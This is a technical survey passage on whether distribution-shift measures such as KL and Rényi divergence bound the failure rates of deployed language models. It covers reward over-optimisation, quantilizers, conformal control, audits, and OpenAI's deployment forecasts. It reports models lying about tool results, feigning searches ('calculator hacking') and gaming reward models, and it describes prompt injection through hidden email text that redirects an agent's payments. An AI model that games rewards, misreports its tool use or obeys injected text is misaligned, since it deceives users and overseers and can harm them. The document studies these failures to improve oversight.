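Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. They subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, in the hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep its good behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the share of responses scoring above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their counterexample has four steps:

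1. Start with the original model, whose scores have a mean of 0, and choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of the responses that score above t to c/t, where c is any positive number. Keep their relative probabilities the same, and scale down all other responses to compensate.
3. The average score is now at least about c, because a share c/t of the responses score more than t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × ln((c/t)/Q(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

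The average score can therefore rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily small. Suppose the share of scores above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats when t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a language model choosing one token at a time can produce the altered distribution.

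If the score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, the model can earn very high scores without producing better responses. The same holds if harm replaces the score, so average harm could rise without limit while the KL divergence approached zero. The failure rate would still stay within the KL bound, because only one response in 100,000 scores above the threshold when t = 1,000,000. As in Schwarzer and Niekum's example, the divergence limits the frequency of extreme outcomes but not their severity.

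Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts, most of the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. Errors probably depend on quality in real reward models, so this result does not show that the penalty works in practice.

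Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a limit that uses Rényi divergences of orders above 1:

rise in average score ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2).

Here C measures the spread of the original model's scores, and K is a constant that depends on α and θ. θ describes the tail and is 2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one and below 1 for heavier tails. A fixed Rényi divergence therefore rules out an unlimited rise, but a fixed KL divergence does not.

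The limit is too loose to certify a small change. With θ = 1/2 and order 2, it allows a rise of almost 9C even when the two models are identical. It also excludes tails as heavy as 1/t³. For those, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler limit at order 2:

rise in average score ≤ standard deviation × √(e^(D_2) − 1).

This requires only that the original scores have a finite standard deviation, as scores with a 1/t³ tail do. In the example above, the order-2 divergence rises from 13.8 nats at t = 10,000 to 18.4 nats at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls. A limit on the order-2 divergence would therefore have excluded both shifts.

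### Penalising large ratios

Training can penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to controlling the Rényi divergence of order 2. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) does this by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train models on human preferences. Huang, Zhan and Xie show that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting, and prove that their version reduces the harm from optimising an imperfect score too far.

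A result from Zhang and colleagues helps explain the difference. Under a KL limit, the model with the highest average score multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Under an order-2 Rényi limit, the multiplier is proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get zero probability. The multiplier for a response 10 points above the threshold is then 10 times as large as for a response 1 point above it. With a multiplier of e^score, it would be about 8,100 times as large.

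The order-2 Rényi divergence also limits failures more tightly than KL divergence does. If training keeps the chi-squared divergence at 1, the order-2 divergence is 0.69 nats, and p can be at most 0.0055 when q is 0.00003. A KL divergence of 0.69 nats would allow p to reach 0.097.

Zhang and colleagues compared the penalties by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They made its reward scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and later collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and then levelled off. The penalty had the same weight at every order, and higher-order divergences are never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from penalising more strongly rather than from the choice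 of divergence.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer directly caps the density ratio between its own distribution of actions and a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to a system that always picks the highest-scoring action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the proof that a quantilizer using the top tenth never makes an action more than 10 times as likely as in the base distribution.

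If every action has a cost of zero or more, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. This holds however heavy the tail of the costs is. For failures, the bound becomes the max-divergence limit p ≤ 10q, where p and q are the failure probabilities under the deployed and base distributions, and applying it doesn't require estimating a divergence.

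The guarantee can fail if the score leaves out benefits as well as costs. Suppose the base distribution has large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits. The top tenth by score might contain most of the harms and none of the benefits. Carey proves that a quantilizer has no performance guarantee when the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad.

Repeated use also weakens the cap. Five successive decisions, each drawn from the top tenth, can make a sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For a language model, ranking whole responses is therefore safer than ranking individual tokens.

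Carey tested quantilizers on three computer-control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. On all three tasks, their true performance was better than that of systems trained only to maximise the score. But they clearly beat simple imitation of human players on only one task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human attempts, so they only approximated the distribution that the guarantee applies to.

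### Choosing the cap from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap, β, using records from a model already known to be safe enough. The method gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of its probability under the new model and β times its probability under the safe model. As β increases, the result moves from nearly the safe model to nearly the new one.

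The method starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each step, it reweights the failures in the safe model's records by their density ratios. It then allows for the next, unseen case by treating it as a certain failure with the largest possible weight. It stops raising β before the total exceeds the failure rate the user will tolerate.

In the running example, the records contain 100,000 trials and no failures, so only the allowance remains. It is about r/(100,000 + r), where r is the largest density ratio, so a tolerance of 0.0003 permits ratios up to about 30. The rule of three permitted a ratio of only 10 for the same tolerance, because it gives a 95% upper limit, while this method controls an average.

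The guarantee also includes a term for instability:

expected loss ≤ a + max(a, B − a) × s,

where a is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and s limits the average relative change in β when one trial in the data changes. For yes-or-no failures B is 1. With a tolerance of 0.0003 and an s of 0.01, the guaranteed limit is 0.0103, more than 30 times the tolerance. A target for rare failures therefore requires a very stable β.

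The guarantee is an average over contexts and calibration samples, so it does not hold separately for each user or kind of request. It also requires contexts to stay the same and the safe model to already meet the tolerance. Exact weights take too long to compute over many rounds, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them in their experiments. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified protein-design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals broke the rules. The method kept this rate under control, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control. These tolerances are thousands of times higher than the failure rates in the running example.

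### Auditing one behaviour

A developer can also compare the two models only on the behaviour that matters. Two models can be equally toxic but have a large divergence because they phrase everything differently. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to an old and a new model, score each response from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, and test whether the distribution of scores has changed. The auditor does not need the token probabilities.

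The test works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary money. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network uses earlier results to choose a function φ that separates the two models' scores. Each prompt multiplies the money by

1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score).

The test reports a change when the money reaches 20 units. If the distributions are the same, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the result after every batch and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Dividing each multiplier by e^ε makes the test tolerate a distance of up to ε between the score distributions.

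Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. In a separate comparison of translation quality, 100 prompts were enough to distinguish two models in nearly every run.

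These sample sizes apply to changes that affect many responses. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. The test is also slow to detect rare failures. Because φ lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, each failure by the new model less than doubles the money, so reaching 20 units takes at least five failures. If the new model fails once in 10,000 prompts, five failures take about 50,000 prompts on average. A fresh test of the new model would need only 30,000 trials without a failure to show that its failure rate on the same contexts is below 0.0001.

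## Whether measured shift predicts failure rates in deployment

The limits on p must hold for the worst shift of a given size, and most real shifts are probably milder. A measured distance could therefore forecast failures well even when the limit it implies is too high to be useful. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on this, although most measure something other than a KL or Rényi divergence.

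### Distance between prompts and answer quality

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared changes in users' prompts with changes in how well models answered them. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, by type of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy user) and by place. They then trained three small open models on each of 27 sets of prompts and tested the resulting 81 models on prompts from other groups.

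GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a second model trained on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. It judged which response was better on 100 prompts for each of 192 combinations of training and test group. The loss rate is the share of comparisons lost by the model trained on a different group from the test prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum estimated the distance between training and test prompts in four ways, using 1,000 prompts from each set. MAUVE compares how the two sets are spread over clusters of embeddings, and equals 1 for identical distributions. The Δ-score is the probability that a test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. Perplexity measures how badly a model trained on the training prompts predicts the test prompts. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets share.

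| Groups differ by | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% |

All four measures show the smallest shift between types of user, yet models lost comparisons about twice as often across user types as they did over time. Perplexity was even lower between types of user than between random samples. The measures tracked performance better within a single kind of shift. As the time between training and test prompts grew, MAUVE showed a larger shift and models lost more often. Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, less than the average of 88%. But Seegmiller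 and Preum report no correlation coefficient for any measure, so their results do not show which one tracked performance best.

The design of the comparison may explain part of the mismatch. In the tests over time, both models were trained on prompts from many of the same months, so they should have been fairly similar. In the tests between types of user, the two models were trained on prompts from different people. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so the second model may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

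LENS is also limited as evidence about safety evaluations because it measures the quality of answers, and the changes that affect quality may differ from those that affect safety. In addition, it compares deployment prompts with training prompts, whereas the bounds on p compare them with test prompts.

MAUVE, the closest of the four measures to the divergences defined earlier, uses the KL divergence from each distribution to a mixture of the two. If the mixture contains P with weight λ, the divergence from P to the mixture is at most ln(1/λ). MAUVE is therefore finite even when deployment contains prompts that could never appear in the test, but its value is almost the same whether the test includes a kind of prompt very rarely or never.

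### Calibrated thresholds under shift

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target. Suppose a filter blocks any action with a risk score above the threshold. The developer tries different thresholds on n labelled cases and picks the most permissive one for which

(harmful actions allowed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 499 calibration cases and a target error rate of 2%, the filter may allow up to nine harmful actions in those cases. The method guarantees that the expected error rate on the next case is at most 2% if that case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A shift between calibration and use can break the guarantee.

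Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied whether measured shift predicts failure rates for agents that call software tools in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. An attacker might hide text in an email to make the agent pay the wrong account. A filter compares each argument of a tool call, such as the account number, with untrusted text and with the user's request, and blocks arguments that look too much like the untrusted text. If the blocking threshold meets its target error rate on the calibration distribution, the error rate after a shift is at most that target plus the total variation distance between the calibration and shifted distributions.

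Rahman and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the filter's scores to test how errors grew with measured shift. A fixed threshold for recipients and accounts exceeded its 2% target once the total variation reached about 0.41. The bound on the error rate at that point is 43%, more than 20 times the actual rate. The correlation between total variation and the error rate was only 0.10 for this threshold and 0.19 for a single threshold covering all arguments. They also report that errors under the recipient and account threshold stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% at all nine noise levels, so the crossing at 0.41 probably describes individual runs rather than averages. They suggest recalibrating when total variation approaches the crossing point, but the correlations are too weak for total variation to give a reliable warning.

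Their other tests suggest that the kind of shift matters more than its size. In one, they calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a fourth with different tools, argument names and surroundings. The two sets of contexts did not overlap, so the total variation between them was 1 and the KL divergence was infinite. Conformal thresholds set separately for each type of argument still met the 2% target in all 24 conditions, with a highest error rate of 1.5%. This was partly because the thresholds were strict, and they also blocked or altered 42% of harmless arguments.

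In another test, the attacks stayed much the same, but the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the material the filter read. The filter, which relied on matching words, became worse than random guessing at recognising attacks. A single threshold calibrated on the original attacks then had an average error rate of 4.8% and a worst rate of 60%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but blocked or altered 84% of harmless arguments.

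Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested thresholds that a system's confidence must exceed before it answers. The thresholds were meant to limit ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong person in a document or answering a question incorrectly. When calibration and test cases came from the same dataset, thresholds certified for a target error rate almost never let errors exceed it. With the strongest method, one of 409 thresholds did so over five random splits. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another with a 10% target, 14 of 16 thresholds failed.

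Kotte did not measure the distance between datasets, but the error rates on the new datasets are enough to explain the failures. Before any filtering, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases. If a system answers a share e of cases with an error rate of at most 10%, its overall error rate is at most 0.1e + (1 − e), even if it would be wrong on every case it declines. Whatever the threshold, a model that is wrong on 40% of cases must therefore decline at least a third of them to meet the 10% target, and one that is wrong on 84% must decline at least 82%.

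A much smaller shift can also make a threshold miss its target if it favours the cases that the model gets wrong. Kotte oversampled difficult cases by up to three times, so no case became more than three times as likely and the max-divergence was at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The share of settings that missed their target rose from 8% to 56%.

Updating the threshold after each observed error reduced failures from 15 of 25 settings to one when Kotte split datasets by their original order to imitate gradual drift. It did not help with the move to a new dataset, where 14 of 16 thresholds still failed. A monitor that was given the correct answer to every case, including those it declined, had no failures in the same 16 tests. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the answers it gives cannot guarantee a target under arbitrary shifts if it ever answers. A developer who could check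 every case could measure the failure rate in deployment directly, without inferring it from a divergence.

### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues estimated deployment failure rates before release without using a distance measure. They had a new model continue earlier ChatGPT conversations and used the share of its responses that were failures as their forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

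They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, advice on violent crime and lying about the results of tools. Another model applied the same written criteria to simulated and real responses. Across 60 combinations of model and failure, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. These are the four most instructive forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

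| Failure | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, whereas an estimate that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times too low. The forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was almost exactly right.

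Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, the team registered plans to compare its forecasts with two baselines. The first assumed that each failure rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The second was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, and this comparison covered nine kinds of failure. The team registered its first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors in the baseline figures.

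The table shows the probability of results at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated before outcomes were seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after outcomes were seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption of no change. It beat Challenging Prompts after the update, but the correction weakened this result, and Williams and colleagues do not treat the corrected figure as confirmatory. Only the forecasts made before the release could have informed the decision to release the model, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

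The simulation looks better on failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its predictions were closer than GPT-5.2's rates for eight of these 11 failures, but for only three of the other nine. This advantage is hard to use because a developer does not know in advance which rates will change that much. The simulation was also better at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts was right in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, on which none of the models had failed any test prompts.

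### Separating changes in prompts from errors in simulation

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in the conversations. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The model and the simulation were the same in both runs, so any difference in failure rate came from the conversations. The failure rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

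Williams and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses to its own conversations with its real responses in production. The difference, which came from the simulation, accounted for most of the largest errors. For calculator hacking, the overall error was a factor of 21, of which the conversations contributed a factor of at most about 2.5, so the simulation contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in how the simulation generated responses, which they have since fixed.

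The factor of 2.5 is direct evidence about the quantity that the limits on p are meant to control. It suggests that changes in what users wrote had a modest effect on the tracked failures between two versions of ChatGPT released a few months apart. An estimated divergence could hardly have shown this. By the KL inequality, a shift of 0.0003 nats is enough to raise a failure rate from 40 to 100 per 100,000, and the worst-case estimation error given earlier for 100,000 samples is much larger, at about 0.012 nats.

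The simulation still assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although system prompt updates may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the latest conversations might have reduced the error. A new tool or group of users could cause a larger change than any in their data.

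In a test with a much larger change of prompts, 100,000 WildChat conversations replaced recent traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and predictions of which of two models would fail more often were right 63.9% of the time. WildChat was more than a year old when GPT-5 was released, and its users had been talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Seegmiller and Preum found large shifts between periods within WildChat itself, so it probably differed considerably from OpenAI's recent traffic. The old prompts still gave the right order of magnitude for most failures.

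Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to private conversations. They would usually lack the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to recognise deception and similar faults. Forecasts for these faults were off by an average factor of 3.1 without that reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results all concern failures common enough to be counted in a sample. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, but a deployment of a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. Williams and colleagues also searched production data for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none in GPT-5.4. They designed the search to detect any behaviour that occurred more than about three times in 100,000 responses, assuming it would notice anything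 that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

### Extrapolating from the highest risk scores

Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rarer failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They calculate how close the model comes to failing on each prompt, rather than waiting for it to fail. A prompt with probability r of producing a harmful response has a risk score of −ln(−ln r). They then plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

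Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, which gives it a score of −1.93. If the fitted line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast for the riskiest of a million prompts is −0.43, or a 21% chance of a harmful response. This forecast is possible even if the test produced no harmful responses.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight beyond the observed scores, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will produce the highest scores in deployment. A test drawn from the right distribution can still be too small to include a rare attack. Schwarzer and Niekum's earlier result showed that two distributions can be very close in KL divergence while their highest scores differ greatly.

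Experiments showed that the forecast could fail even without a shift. The smaller test set and the larger simulated deployment both came from the same pool of WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Each prompt's score was the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast probability was about 60 times too low.

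A shift between test and deployment prompts made the forecasts worse in another experiment, where a small model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. When test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. At each step they split a set of training prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to be safer reduced it by a factor of less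 than six. In a simulated maze with rare traps, their method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training.

The gains were smaller on real prompts. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. The first attempts, which used a stronger method and a badly placed KL penalty, had ruined the models' ability to reply normally.

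The training also reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59 under the shift from mild to stronger attacks, but it needed examples of the stronger attacks. A developer who has such examples can already test the model on them, so the training is most useful when the same kinds of attack will recur in many later evaluations.

The gentler training also shows that two models can be close on average but differ greatly in their worst behaviour. In the password game, it produced a KL divergence of only 0.00046 nats from the original model, but the highest probability of leaking a held-out password fell by a factor of about 400 on average. An increase in that probability could be just as hard to see in the KL divergence.

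### Why distance and failure rate come apart

Let f be the probability that the model fails in a given context, and suppose that it is the same in testing and deployment. Then q is the average of f over test contexts, and p is the average of w × f, where w is the density ratio. Because w averages 1 over test contexts, the difference between p and q is exactly the covariance of w and f:

p − q = ρ × (standard deviation of w) × (standard deviation of f).

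Here ρ is the correlation between w and f over test contexts. The standard deviation of w is √(e^(D_2) − 1), so the order-2 Rényi divergence measures how much the contexts have changed. It gives no information about ρ, which measures whether the model fails in the contexts that became more common. This formula gives the sharper order-2 limit on p when ρ is 1 and every context either always or never produces a failure.

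In the example with three kinds of prompt, the standard deviation of w is 0.49. If q is 0.00003 and each context either always or never fails, p can exceed q by at most 0.0027. If every failure involves an attack prompt, which is ten times as common in deployment, p exceeds q by 0.00027, so ρ is 0.1. If every failure involves a routine prompt, p is slightly lower than q, so the same divergence is compatible with either a tenfold rise in the failure rate or a small fall.

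Many changes in how people use a model probably have a ρ close to zero. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to find what explained the distances they had measured. Later prompts were longer and gave more instructions about format, heavy users relied on templates, and prompts from different places differed in language and culture. Distance measures detect these differences easily, but a request for bullet points is unlikely to make a model more dangerous. The earlier shift from ten languages to one has a divergence of 2.3 nats at every order, but it leaves the failure rate unchanged (p = q) if the model fails equally often in every language. By contrast, the earlier shift that raised the failure rate from 0.00003 to 0.001 has a KL divergence of only 0.0025 nats.

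*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares picking the safest model using past requests with picking it in hindsight. Using past requests raised the harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030 when the requests were split at random, and by 0.045 to 0.113 when whole categories were held out. Every held-out category has probability zero in the data used for the choice, so the KL divergence is infinite whichever categories are held out. Yet with two models to choose from, the increase ranged from 0.013 to 0.118 depending on the categories. The divergence could not have predicted this ninefold range.

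When a test produces no failures, the developer can't use failures to estimate ρ. Risk scores like those Jones and colleagues use could help, since they vary even when no response fails. The developer could check whether the prompts that are becoming more common also have higher scores. This check would still miss prompts that appear in neither the test nor the log.

Unrecorded differences between testing and deployment cause a separate problem, because they change f even when the recorded context stays the same. In OpenAI's experiment, the same model responding to the same conversations failed at very different rates in the simulation and in production. The divergence between the two sets of recorded conversations was zero, so no distance calculated from them could have revealed the error.

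An assumption about the missing information can restore a limit. Suppose that, given the recorded context, no state of the missing information is more than Γ times as likely in deployment as in testing. Applying the max-divergence limit within each context gives

p ≤ Γ × r,

where r is the failure rate after correcting for changes in the recorded contexts. If r is at most 0.0003, as in the running example with a largest density ratio of 10, a Γ of 8 allows p to reach 0.0024. The developer cannot estimate Γ from records that omit the information. They would have to record more, or judge from knowledge of the system how different the two settings could be.

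None of these studies estimates a Rényi divergence between test and deployment prompts or compares the resulting limit with an observed failure rate. The inequalities are theorems, but an experiment could show how often an estimated divergence is too low to cover the real rise in failures, and how far above the real rate the limit usually falls. The easiest first experiment would compare two versions of one model, because a developer can calculate the density ratio of every response and count failures under both versions. For prompts, researchers could split a public collection such as WildChat by date, estimate the divergence at several orders from part of the data, and check the limits against failure rates in the rest.
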